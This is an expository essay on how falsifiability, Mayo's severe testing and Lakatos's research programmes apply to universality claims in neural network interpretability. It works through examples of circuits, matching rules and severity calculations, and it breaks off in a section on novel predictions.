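# Falsifiability and severe testing of universality claims in neural network interpretability

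## Features, circuits and the claim that networks converge

Universality is the hypothesis that neural networks trained separately develop the same internal parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network computes its answers by examining its internal workings. Researchers may spend months analyzing a single network, and they usually hope their findings hold for other networks too. A universality claim makes that hope testable, at least in principle. Testing is awkward in practice because two networks never agree exactly, and researchers have to decide how much disagreement counts against the claim. Philosophers of science have argued over such decisions in physics and other sciences for more than a century.

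### Inside a small network

A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers. In a network that sorts photographs, each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron has a numerical value, its activation, that depends on the photograph. To compute an activation, the network multiplies the activations in the layer below by weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every photograph. It then adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero.

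Suppose one neuron has the value 1 when the photograph contains wheels, and another has the value 1 when it contains car windows. A neuron in the next layer receives both with weight 1, and its constant is −1.5. For a photograph of a car, the total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron is active. For a bicycle, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which becomes zero. The neuron detects cars, or at least things with wheels and windows. This example simplifies a real neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, described by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) in *Zoom In*, one of the field's founding essays. That neuron responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

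Wheel, window and car are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a feature has its own neuron, but often it corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. For example, one layer after its car neuron, InceptionV1 has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. To separate such mixtures, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few learned features.

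A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The wheel, window and car neurons, with the weights that join them, form a circuit. A researcher can check a proposed circuit with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to weights or activations. If the researcher sets the weight from the window neuron to zero, the total for a car photograph drops to −0.5, so the car neuron should become inactive. If it stays active, the proposed circuit is wrong.

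Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the network's errors on example data. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) characterise a deep learning system by its architecture (the layout of layers and connections), its data, its task, and a learning rule that includes the random starting weights. They also point out that experimenters can record every weight and activation during training, which is an advantage few sciences have. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices. Comparing two runs that differ only in seed is the simplest test of universality, because everything the experimenter chose on purpose is the same in both.

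Shuffling the neurons within a layer, and their connections to match, doesn't change what a network computes, so a wheel detector might be neuron 12 in one training run and neuron 340 in the next. Every comparison between networks therefore needs a matching rule, a procedure that decides whether a feature or circuit in one network counts as the same as one in another. The result depends a good deal on which rule the researcher picks.

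### The universality hypothesis

Researchers tested whether networks converge before the idea was called universality. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a million-image dataset, differing only in their random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To see whether they also worked the same way internally, the researchers matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it most strongly over the validation images. Some pairs were nearly perfect, but other neurons had no good match. The share of neurons with no correlation above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three, and 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes.

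Five years later Olah and colleagues gave the idea its present form and extended it from features to circuits: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the last of three claims, all of which they called speculative. They noted that the biologist Theodor Schwann had also made three claims about cells in 1839, and that the third was badly wrong. They described their own evidence as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in several image classifiers of different design, as well as detectors for boundaries between fine detail and smooth texture.

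Olah and colleagues were also cautious about correlation. A fur texture detector and a dog body detector would be active on many of the same photographs, and the correlation would look like a shared feature even though the two are importantly different. They wanted a harder test, in which a researcher would first characterise a feature thoroughly, then show that this feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many networks, and finally show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours each time.

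Whether universality holds affects how researchers should study neural networks. Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine a world in which every animal species had a completely unrelated anatomy. Nobody would seriously study anatomy in general, only that of humans and a few domestic animals. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on network after network. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of important networks and hope, in Olah and colleagues' words, that these "stop changing every year". The question also has a more immediate bearing on method, because much of the detailed work in the field uses very small networks, which a person can take apart completely. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, note that the findings should transfer to the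 large models people actually use if universality holds. If it fails, effort would be better spent on automated tools that work on the large models directly.

### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are common principles, but that any given network implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In the car example, strong universality predicts a wheel-and-window circuit in every run, while weak universality predicts only that each run will assemble cars out of parts, which in one run may be headlights and number plates.

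In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find weak universality supported by attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and scales. They judge strong universality less well supported, since the evidence for it comes mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. If only weak universality holds, they add, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others.

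Papers do not use "strong" and "weak" consistently. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "strong" for the idea that all models necessarily converge on some fundamental computational primitives. Its "weak" version says that features depend on the task, dataset and architecture, and that different models converge on similar features given those constraints. This weak version is close to what Chughtai and colleagues call strong. So if two runs differing only in seed learned different features, one reader could report the result as a failure of strong universality and another could report the same result as a failure of weak universality. From here on, this report uses Chughtai and colleagues' definitions, which are more useful for testing because they separate what is shared from how it is implemented.

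### Four ways to leave a claim open

One universality claim might be "networks trained on this task learn circuit C", where the task is recognising cars and C is the circuit that joins wheels and windows. A sceptic trains a new network, looks for C and does not find it. As the claim is worded, a defender has at least four ways to deny that this result refutes it.

The defender of a universality claim can say that the sceptic trained the wrong kind of network, perhaps one that was smaller or had seen fewer photographs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that this problem affects the whole field. Researchers study particular trained models and draw conclusions about models in general, but they have no settled account of what a representative sample would be. If nobody has specified which networks a claim covers, its defender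 can exclude each failure after the fact.

Another reply concerns what networks are supposed to share. Suppose the sceptic's network does have a car detector, but one built from headlights and number plates. The claim about the circuit then fails, but the claim about the car feature survives, as does the still looser claim that networks build objects out of parts. A defender who never wrote down what C consists of can move to a looser claim without seeming to concede anything. Existing definitions of a feature don't help much. *Zoom In* defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, though in practice it uses directions. Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict a concept and also causally affect the concept's expression, and Chughtai and colleagues note in a footnote that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give.

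Universality claims also depend on what counts as the same component. Trott lists five respects in which components of two language models might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when they appear in training, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight space they occupy. Components can match in some respects and differ in others. Trott examined attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, in nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. He focused on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). These heads emerged at about the same point in every size, after roughly a thousand training steps, but their position varied considerably more. They therefore count as the same heads by timing, but only loosely by location. If defenders of universality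 can choose the criterion after seeing the data, they will usually find one that supports their claim.

Finally, "networks learn C" has no quantifier. Like "dogs have four legs", which people still accept after seeing a three-legged dog, it can be read as allowing exceptions. It could mean that all runs learn C, that most do, or that some do. One failure refutes "all". Refuting "most" takes a count over a fair sample, and no finite number of failures can refute "some", since the next run might succeed.

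With all four gaps closed, the claim might be that in at least 18 of 20 runs of this architecture on this dataset, differing only in seed, some neuron in the fourth layer receives positive weights from a wheel feature and a window feature, and setting either weight to zero at least halves its response to cars. (The numbers are made up, and a real version would also have to define the wheel and window features.) Three failed runs would refute this claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of circuits in small transformers, defends numerical thresholds of this sort because a claim that misses a threshold set before the analysis "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The study credits three of its most useful results to thresholds that made a failure unambiguous.

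### Falsifiability, and who takes the blame

This exercise applies a standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in the 1930s that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some possible observation. His argument rests on a logical asymmetry between proof and disproof. A single run without C disproves the claim that all runs contain it, but even a thousand runs with C do not prove that claim.

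Interpretability researchers have adopted falsifiability as a standard, at least in principle. Olah and colleagues wrote that circuits are "very much falsifiable", since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field. On their account, a valid mechanistic explanation concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to entities that really exist in the network, traces a step-by-step causal chain, and is falsifiable. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they explain that last condition as yielding testable predictions.

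In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for interpretations with a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure, and judge that many current ones fall short. Intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one.

The weight-editing test and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition both apply primarily to an explanation of one network. A universality claim covers many networks, so it needs its own predictions. In a set of twenty networks, each circuit description might pass its own editing test while the claim that all twenty share a circuit remains too vague for any result to refute.

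And even a precise general claim does not face the evidence alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge as a whole, so philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem. To derive an observation O from a hypothesis H, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ about instruments, measures and conditions:

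(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If O fails to appear, logic says only that at least one item in the bracket is false. It does not say which.

The 2015 study of convergent learning illustrates this, though Li and colleagues did not use the philosophers' terms. To get from the claim that the four networks learned the same features to the prediction that their neurons will pair up, one must also assume that each feature occupies a single neuron, that a high correlation indicates sameness, and that matching features sit in the same layer. In the fourth layer, 92% of neurons failed to pair up. Li and colleagues wrote that either the representations were unique to each network or one-to-one matching was too crude to reveal what they shared.

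Li and colleagues then checked two of the assumptions. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear dependence, changed the results little, so the choice of measure was probably not to blame. They then dropped the requirement of one neuron per feature and tried to predict each neuron in one network from a small weighted group in another. In the first two layers this worked nearly as well as using all the neurons, with an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. This gave some support to blaming the matching rule in those layers. In the third to fifth layers the predictions were poor even with no limit on the size of the group. In the fifth, the unrestricted version had an average error of 0.484, slightly worse than the 0.477 of the most heavily restricted one. The deeper representations might really differ, but Li and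 colleagues allowed that their fitting procedure might have found a bad solution. The test therefore relied on a further auxiliary assumption, that the fitting procedure had worked.

A faulty auxiliary assumption can also make a false claim look true, as with the fur and dog detectors. Newer instruments rest on assumptions too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is already committed to the theory that features are sparse and lie along linear directions. When SAE features differ between two networks, a defender of universality can blame the SAE, and may be right.

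It would be foolish to forbid researchers from blaming the instrument or another auxiliary assumption when a prediction fails, because instruments do go wrong and a researcher who dropped a hypothesis after every failed prediction would soon have none left. But if this defence is always allowed, researchers never have to give up a hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a partial remedy from the physicist David Deutsch, who prefers explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust them to absorb contrary data. This criterion gives a reason to distrust a claim that has needed many adjustments, but it does not settle whether a particular adjustment was justified. Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests and Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes both offer more definite ways to judge which defences of a universality claim are legitimate.

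## Severe testing: when passing a test is evidence

A claim can meet Popper's standard and still have passed only easy tests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around this problem, beginning with *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). Popper insisted that only severe tests can support a theory, but Mayo thinks he never worked out what severity was. Her definition relies on error probabilities, which describe how often a method would lead to a wrong conclusion. She calls the approach error statistics.

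### Weak and strong severity

Mayo's weak principle only rules out evidence. If a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement between the data and a claim, even if the claim were false, then the agreement is not evidence for the claim. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test" in *How My Book Begins* (2019), an extract from *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). For example, a program might report a wheel-and-window circuit in every network, including networks with random weights. Its report on a trained network might well be correct, but it would not be evidence that the network contains the circuit.

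Under the strong principle, passing a test counts as evidence for a claim when the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none. Mayo's *Severity* (2019), another extract from the same book, illustrates this with bathroom scales. Before a trip, Mayo weighs herself on three scales, which agree closely and all register the extra three pounds when she picks up three one-pound books. After the trip, all three show that she has gained four or five pounds, and they still weigh the books correctly. Any one scale might be faulty, but for the conclusion that she gained weight to be wrong, all three would have to weigh the books correctly and Mayo incorrectly. The conclusion is therefore more reliable than any single reading. Because Mayo already knows what the books weigh, she can tell that the scales would have revealed an error. To get the same assurance, an interpretability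 researcher needs some networks whose circuits are already known.

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, gave the strong principle a mathematical form. A claim C passes a severe test T with result x on two conditions. The result must agree with C and, if C were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with C less well. Severity is the probability in the second condition:

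SEV(T, x, C) = Pr(T produces a result that fits C less well than x does; C is false).

"C is false" usually covers many possibilities, which give different probabilities. When C says that a quantity exceeds a threshold, one calculates as if the quantity were exactly at the threshold, because that is the false case hardest to tell from a true one. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) works through a case in which 100 temperature readings from a body of water average 152 degrees, with a standard error of one degree. If the true mean were 150, the average would be below 152 about 98% of the time, so "above 150" passes with severity 0.98. Severity is 0.84 for "above 151" and 0.16 for "above 153".

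### Ten runs out of ten

Suppose a researcher trains ten networks that differ only in seed and finds circuit C in all ten. This is weak evidence that more than 90% of such networks have C, because if exactly 90% did, all ten would still have it with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The severity with which the claim passes is the probability of a less favourable result under that same assumption, which is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. The weaker claim that more than 74% have C passes with a severity of about 0.95, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The choice of severity threshold is partly convention, and 0.95 is common.

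The calculation so far assumes that the researcher never misidentifies a circuit. Suppose instead that the detector finds C in every network that has it, but also reports C in 60% of the networks that lack it. If p is the true share of networks that have C, each network tested now produces a positive report with probability p + 0.6(1 − p). This probability reaches 74% when p is only 35%. Ten positive reports out of ten therefore support only the claim that more than 35% of networks have C, at the 0.95 level.

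| Share of networks with C | 10 of 10, perfect detector | 8 of 10, perfect detector | 10 of 10, 60% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 35% | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.95 |
| More than 50% | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| More than 74% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| More than 90% | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Severity depends on the claim, the result and the detector, so the function takes all three as arguments. Mayo and Spanos describe severity as a measure of how well a claim has been probed, and they apply it to the whole procedure. None of the severity values is the probability that the claim is true. Severity also differs from power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size, which researchers can calculate before they have any data. (In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, his review of Mayo's 1996 book in The Bactra Review, Cosma Shalizi admits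 that he once confused the two.) A rule that accepts universality after at least eight successes in ten has the same power whether the score is eight or ten, but the claim "more than 74%" has severity 0.50 with a score of eight and 0.95 with a score of ten.

"More than 90% of these networks contain C" is falsifiable in the statistical sense that a large enough share of failures would count heavily against it. It has survived a test that it might have failed, but it is still weakly tested. Lee and colleagues find that causal and mechanistic approaches yield weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses more often than other interpretability work does. That is an improvement in how researchers word their claims, but it doesn't show how hard anyone has tried to refute them.

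The same calculation applies to sceptics' claims. If a perfect detector finds C in none of ten networks, the claim that fewer than 26% of networks contain C passes with severity 0.95. If the detector misses C in half of the networks that contain it, the same result supports only the claim that fewer than 52% do, at the same severity. Li and colleagues found poor matches in deeper layers, but this result has the same weakness because their fitting procedure may have missed good matches.

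### Searching until something matches

Mayo uses the example of a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. The holes agree very well with the claim that he is a good shot, but they would have agreed with it however badly he shot.

Researchers can overstate the severity of a test without noticing if they search many candidate circuits and report one that passes. Suppose they look for 200 candidate circuits in ten networks. None of the circuits exists in any of the networks, but the detector wrongly reports each circuit in each network 60% of the time, independently. A given candidate is reported in all ten networks with probability 0.6^10, about 0.006, so the chance that at least one of the 200 is reported in all ten is 1 − (1 − 0.006)^200, about 0.70. A researcher who publishes that candidate as though it were the only one tested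 would put the severity for the claim "some networks have this circuit" at 0.994, but it is about 0.30 after accounting for the search.

The choice of metrics and thresholds adds to the problem. Each of Trott's five respects in which components might correspond gives the researcher another chance to find agreement, and so does each possible cut-off for a correlation. Because these attempts overlap, they reduce severity less than independent ones would, but nobody can calculate the reduction unless the researcher kept a record of everything tried. Mayo describes a similar case in which a clinical trialist finds no benefit from a treatment, then searches the data for a subgroup that improved, switching outcome measures along the way. Stopping as soon as the tally looks good also reduces severity.

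Mayo accepts that some claims found by searching are well warranted, as with a DNA match. The researcher with 200 candidates can choose the best one, train ten new networks and look for only that candidate in them. The probability of a spurious perfect score is then 0.006 again.

### How the idea reached neural networks

Psychologists applied severe testing to neural networks before interpretability researchers did. Many scientists had argued that networks trained to recognise objects do so much as people do, because the networks' outputs or activations predict human data well. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that a model with so many free parameters may solve the task in several different ways, and that predicting human data well does little to distinguish them.

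Mayo's *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one of the group's experiments. People and networks learn to sort objects into categories that depend on how the parts are arranged, and both seem to succeed. The experimenters then keep the parts but change the arrangement, so that what was above is now below. People change their answer, but the network doesn't, because it had been relying on the parts. Nothing in the data before the swap could have shown this.

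In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers gives the newer example of Centaur, a model of human behaviour that predicted results better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and colleagues manipulated the materials in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, whereas people recall about seven. The group also built a toolkit for such experiments, and its paper *MindSet* (2024) reports that 15 networks all struggled on many of nine psychological tests. Bowers thinks progress has been slow because reviewers and editors prefer papers that show similarities. This account comes from researchers describing their own rejections, but the incentive is plausible and would apply equally to papers on universality.

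Bowers and colleagues compared networks with people, but their point also applies to comparisons between networks. A picture of a fur coat would distinguish the fur and dog detectors that worried Olah and colleagues, whereas more pictures of dogs might never do so.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, applied severe testing to claims about internal mechanisms. They want researchers to ask, if a proposed mechanism is absent, "how likely is the method to reveal its absence?" For the faulty detector above, the answer is 40%. Their running example is how a language model recalls facts, such as the capital of France. One hypothesis is that certain middle layers work as a lookup table, with some weights recognising the subject and others promoting words associated with it. Vilas and colleagues say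 that the predictions from such a hypothesis should at least differ from those for an untrained network, a control that several interpretability methods have failed. They also say that researchers should check whether another plausible mechanism predicts the same data. Finally, they suggest trying methods on systems whose design the researchers already know, which serve the same purpose as the books on Mayo's scales.

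The field does not yet do this routinely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) examines activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures the change in output. A large change is supposed to show that the proposed circuit carries the information. But the effect can also travel along parallel or normally dormant pathways, so even an incomplete circuit would score well on the usual measure. The paper's audits of ten papers and another thirty found no sections dedicated to such assumptions. The larger audit relied on abstracts and metadata, so its detailed counts are less reliable.

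### Which evidence supports which claim

A researcher may test one claim severely and then report a stronger one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out five principles for keeping the two claims separate, and a preliminary principle that every inference depends on how the researcher made the measurement. They also want researchers to treat their choice of what to study (neurons, features or circuits) as a hypothesis that could be wrong.

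If a simple classifier can read a variable off a network's activations, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues point out that in human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. To show that a network uses the information, researchers must remove or alter it and check that later computations change as expected.

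Even a successful intervention leaves a component's role unclear. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, yet birds that lose the region permanently soon recover. Sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstates what the region contributes. In language models, the measured effect can instead understate a component's contribution, because after a researcher removes an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by predicting beforehand which downstream quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same.

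Finding out how the components work together takes further experiments. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of a motor area show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not. Evidently either half could sustain the plan and restore the other, which recordings alone would not have shown. It makes sense to ask what stays the same across seeds, tasks or model sizes only after establishing how the components work together. The answer may be an algorithm whose components differ from network to network.

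Evidence for universality often tests a weaker claim than the one being made. Suppose a classifier can detect wheels from the activations of all ten networks tested. With a good enough control, this is a fairly severe test of the claim that most such networks represent wheels. But it has almost no severity as a test of the claim that they share a wheel-and-window circuit, because networks with entirely different circuits would also have passed.

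### Does prior plausibility matter?

Bayesian philosophers and statisticians assign each hypothesis a prior probability and update it on the evidence. Severity doesn't use priors, which many Bayesians consider a clear mistake. Suppose only one in 1,000 candidate circuits is universal, and a test passes every universal circuit and 5% of the rest. About 51 of the 1,000 candidates will pass, and one of those will be universal. Each of the 51 has passed with severity 0.95 but has only about a 2% chance of being universal. Ignoring how rare universal circuits are is an example of what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. According to Spanos (2010), the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein contend that this fallacy completely undermines severity.

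Mayo replies that a frequency in a pool is not the probability of one hypothesis. Her example in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014) is Isaac, a student from a town where only one student in a thousand is ready for college. She argues that this does not give Isaac a 0.001 probability of being ready. Achinstein accepts this for probabilities understood as frequencies, but says he means epistemic probability, roughly how strongly one ought to believe something.

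Mayo also distinguishes between a claim being probable and being well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable long before it was well tested, around 2012. She argues that low priors would be the wrong remedy for the painted bull's-eye, because the problem is the method, which could not have exposed an error no matter how believable the claim was.

In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier (2025) sides with Mayo against Howson, on the grounds that Howson misunderstood the classical theory. Dethier also finds that Achinstein relies on largely undefended assumptions about what matters to us when we evaluate hypotheses. But Dethier considers Mayo's positive case no more decisive, and doubts that it would persuade anyone not already sympathetic.

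In interpretability, whether a base rate applies seems to depend on what the researcher is doing. Someone who screens thousands of features for universal ones has a real pool with a base rate, even if it is unknown, and anyone who uses the resulting list will want to know how much of it is false. Mayo can accept this, since *Severity* treats large-scale screening as a task where long-run error rates are key. A single circuit proposed for theoretical reasons has no obvious pool from which to draw a base rate. Readers will disagree about the prior, but they can agree on how easily a false claim could have passed the test.

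### Rivals that nobody has listed

Severity also requires a probability for the data if the claim is false. This is easy for a claim about the share of networks with circuit C, because "false" means some definite lower share. It is harder for the claim that ten networks run the same algorithm, because "false" then covers every other combination of algorithms, including ones nobody has thought of. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* argues that ordinary significance levels assume the hypothesis is true, and criticizes Mayo's 1996 book for being slow to explain how to compute anything on the assumption that it is false. *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (Roberts, 2013) examines the related question of whether Mayo's demand for low error probabilities leaves room for testing high-level theories.

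One possible solution is to compare the claim with a single named rival. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the data, and some statisticians recommend it as a replacement for significance tests. Mayo objects that choosing a bad rival makes it too easy to get a large ratio. For example, ten successes out of ten are about 3.5 billion times more probable if 90% of networks have the circuit than if 10% do, but only about three times more probable than if 80% do.

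Mayo's own answer is to break a large claim into questions small enough that each answer and its denial cover all the possibilities within a statistical model, and to check the model's assumptions separately. Physicists tested general relativity this way. They used data from solar eclipses to test whether the sun bends starlight by more than 0.87 arcseconds, the most that Newtonian physics predicted. To show that gravity was responsible, they then had to refute, one at a time, a series of explanations that would have saved Newton's theory. Some of these fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Physicists could not estimate the effect precisely until they made radio observations of quasars in the 1960s. Mayo concludes that, at any stage, only limited aspects of a theory have passed severe tests.

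This reply gives up a lot. It provides no severity figure for the claim that "these networks run the same algorithm", only for narrower claims, such as that a given feature is present in most runs or that removing it damages the output in a predicted way. A researcher who proposes a new rival can always reopen the larger question. But experiments on networks can test the narrower claims, and a list of the rivals they have excluded is more useful than a single number whose denominator nobody could justify.

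The same reasoning applies to explanations of failure. Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, considers a statistician whose data violate the assumption that errors are independent, and who adopts a new model in which each error depends on earlier ones. The new model fits, but so would many others, so it passes with low severity until someone tests it further. Similarly, a defender of universality who blames a failed match on the sparse autoencoder has chosen that explanation to fit the failure, so it needs a separate test.

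## Lakatos on when a counterexample may be explained away

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who joined Popper's department at the London School of Economics in 1960, noticed that scientists often keep a theory after it has failed a test, and thought they were often right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus, whose theory implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift as the Earth goes round the Sun. The shift is so small that nobody detected it until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. By then astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves. Lakatos wanted a rule that would have let astronomers keep the theory, but not let them blame their telescopes indefinitely for failing to detect the shift.

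### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and worked out where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within one degree of it.

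In 1859 Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit too. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by what astronomers now put at 43 arcseconds a century. He proposed another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen the planet cross the Sun, and it was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, sometimes during eclipses, but never confirmed that it existed. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

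The two proposals came from the same man, protected the same law and had the same logical form. Nobody in 1859 could have called one scientific and the other an excuse. Both gave astronomers a place to look, which Lakatos considered the minimum requirement for rescuing a theory.

Lakatos set out his account in a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Musgrave. He judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share a hard core. The Newtonian hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt consists of the auxiliary assumptions that astronomers also need, such as the number and masses of the planets. Under the programme's negative heuristic, researchers respond to a failed prediction by changing the belt and leaving the core alone. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for making those changes, such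 as looking for another body when a planet departs from its predicted orbit.

A revision is theoretically progressive if the new version keeps the successes of the old one and also predicts something new. It is empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. Lakatos calls a programme progressive when it meets both conditions and degenerating when it doesn't. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions, while the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first. Lakatos wanted every revision to make new predictions, but he wanted them confirmed only "every now and then", since a good programme may go through a long run of failures.

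An ad hoc revision only removes the counterexample. When Niels Bohr's theory of the atom gave the wrong formula for the light that certain molecules emit, his followers replaced the term m² with m(m + 1). The new formula fitted the data, but they had no other reason to believe it. Lakatos also saw that a defender could cheat by adding an unrelated prediction, so the new prediction has to follow from the repair. For example, a defender might say, "This network was too small to learn the circuit, and larger networks will be more accurate." The prediction about accuracy is true, but it has nothing to do with the circuit.

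A counterexample is sometimes the fault of the instrument. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that every atom is built from hydrogen atoms, so atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's, but careful measurements put chlorine at 35.5. Chemists had assumed that their purification procedures left a single kind of atom. Chlorine is in fact a mixture of two, with weights of about 35 and 37 in a ratio of roughly three to one, and chemical methods could not separate them. Prout's defenders needed about a century to win this argument, and until then their opponents had the better evidence. A sparse autoencoder could mislead researchers in a similar way if it merged two features that a network represents separately.

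### Monsters, exceptions and lemmas

Lakatos had already studied how people respond to counterexamples in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), a dialogue in which a class discusses Euler's formula. The formula states that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil offers a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil wants to reject the formula at once, but there are several ways to keep it, and a defender of universality could use any of them in response to a network that lacks circuit C.

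Monster-barring changes a definition so that a counterexample no longer counts, for example by denying that a solid with a cavity is a polyhedron. The defender of C might say that the network never properly learned the task. That is fair if the network also does badly on new examples. If the only sign of bad training is that C is missing, the claim has become true by definition. In monster-adjustment, the defender keeps the case but redescribes it. One could count the hollow cube as two cubes, each of which obeys the formula. Similarly, one could say that the network contains C but spreads it over many neurons. Someone then has to find the scattered circuit and show, with an intervention, that the network uses it.

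Exception-barring restricts the claim to cases where it seems safer. A mathematician might restrict the formula to solids with no cavities or tunnels, and an interpretability researcher might restrict C to networks with more than two layers. This can save a true claim, but it excludes cases without explaining why the claim should stop there. The ban on tunnels also excludes some solids that satisfy the formula, such as a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces (16 − 24 + 10 = 2).

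Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and making it a condition of the theorem. The proof in the dialogue removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for a solid shaped like a picture frame. The theorem should therefore cover only solids that can be flattened this way. For networks, suppose the argument for C was that training penalises large weights and that C does the job with the smallest ones. If the network without C had no such penalty, the defender can make the penalty a condition of the claim. The repaired claim implies that C should appear when researchers switch the penalty on and that other circuits should become more common when they switch it off.

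A defender can answer a counterexample by finding the faulty step in the argument for universality only if there was such an argument. Many universality claims rest on the observation that a circuit turned up in several networks, with no account of why it should. Defenders of these claims can only exclude the exceptions one by one.

### What makes a prediction new

In 1970, Lakatos counted a fact as new only if it was improbable, or even impossible, given what people already knew. Someone who knows that one swan is white and predicts that the next will be white has not predicted a new fact in this sense.

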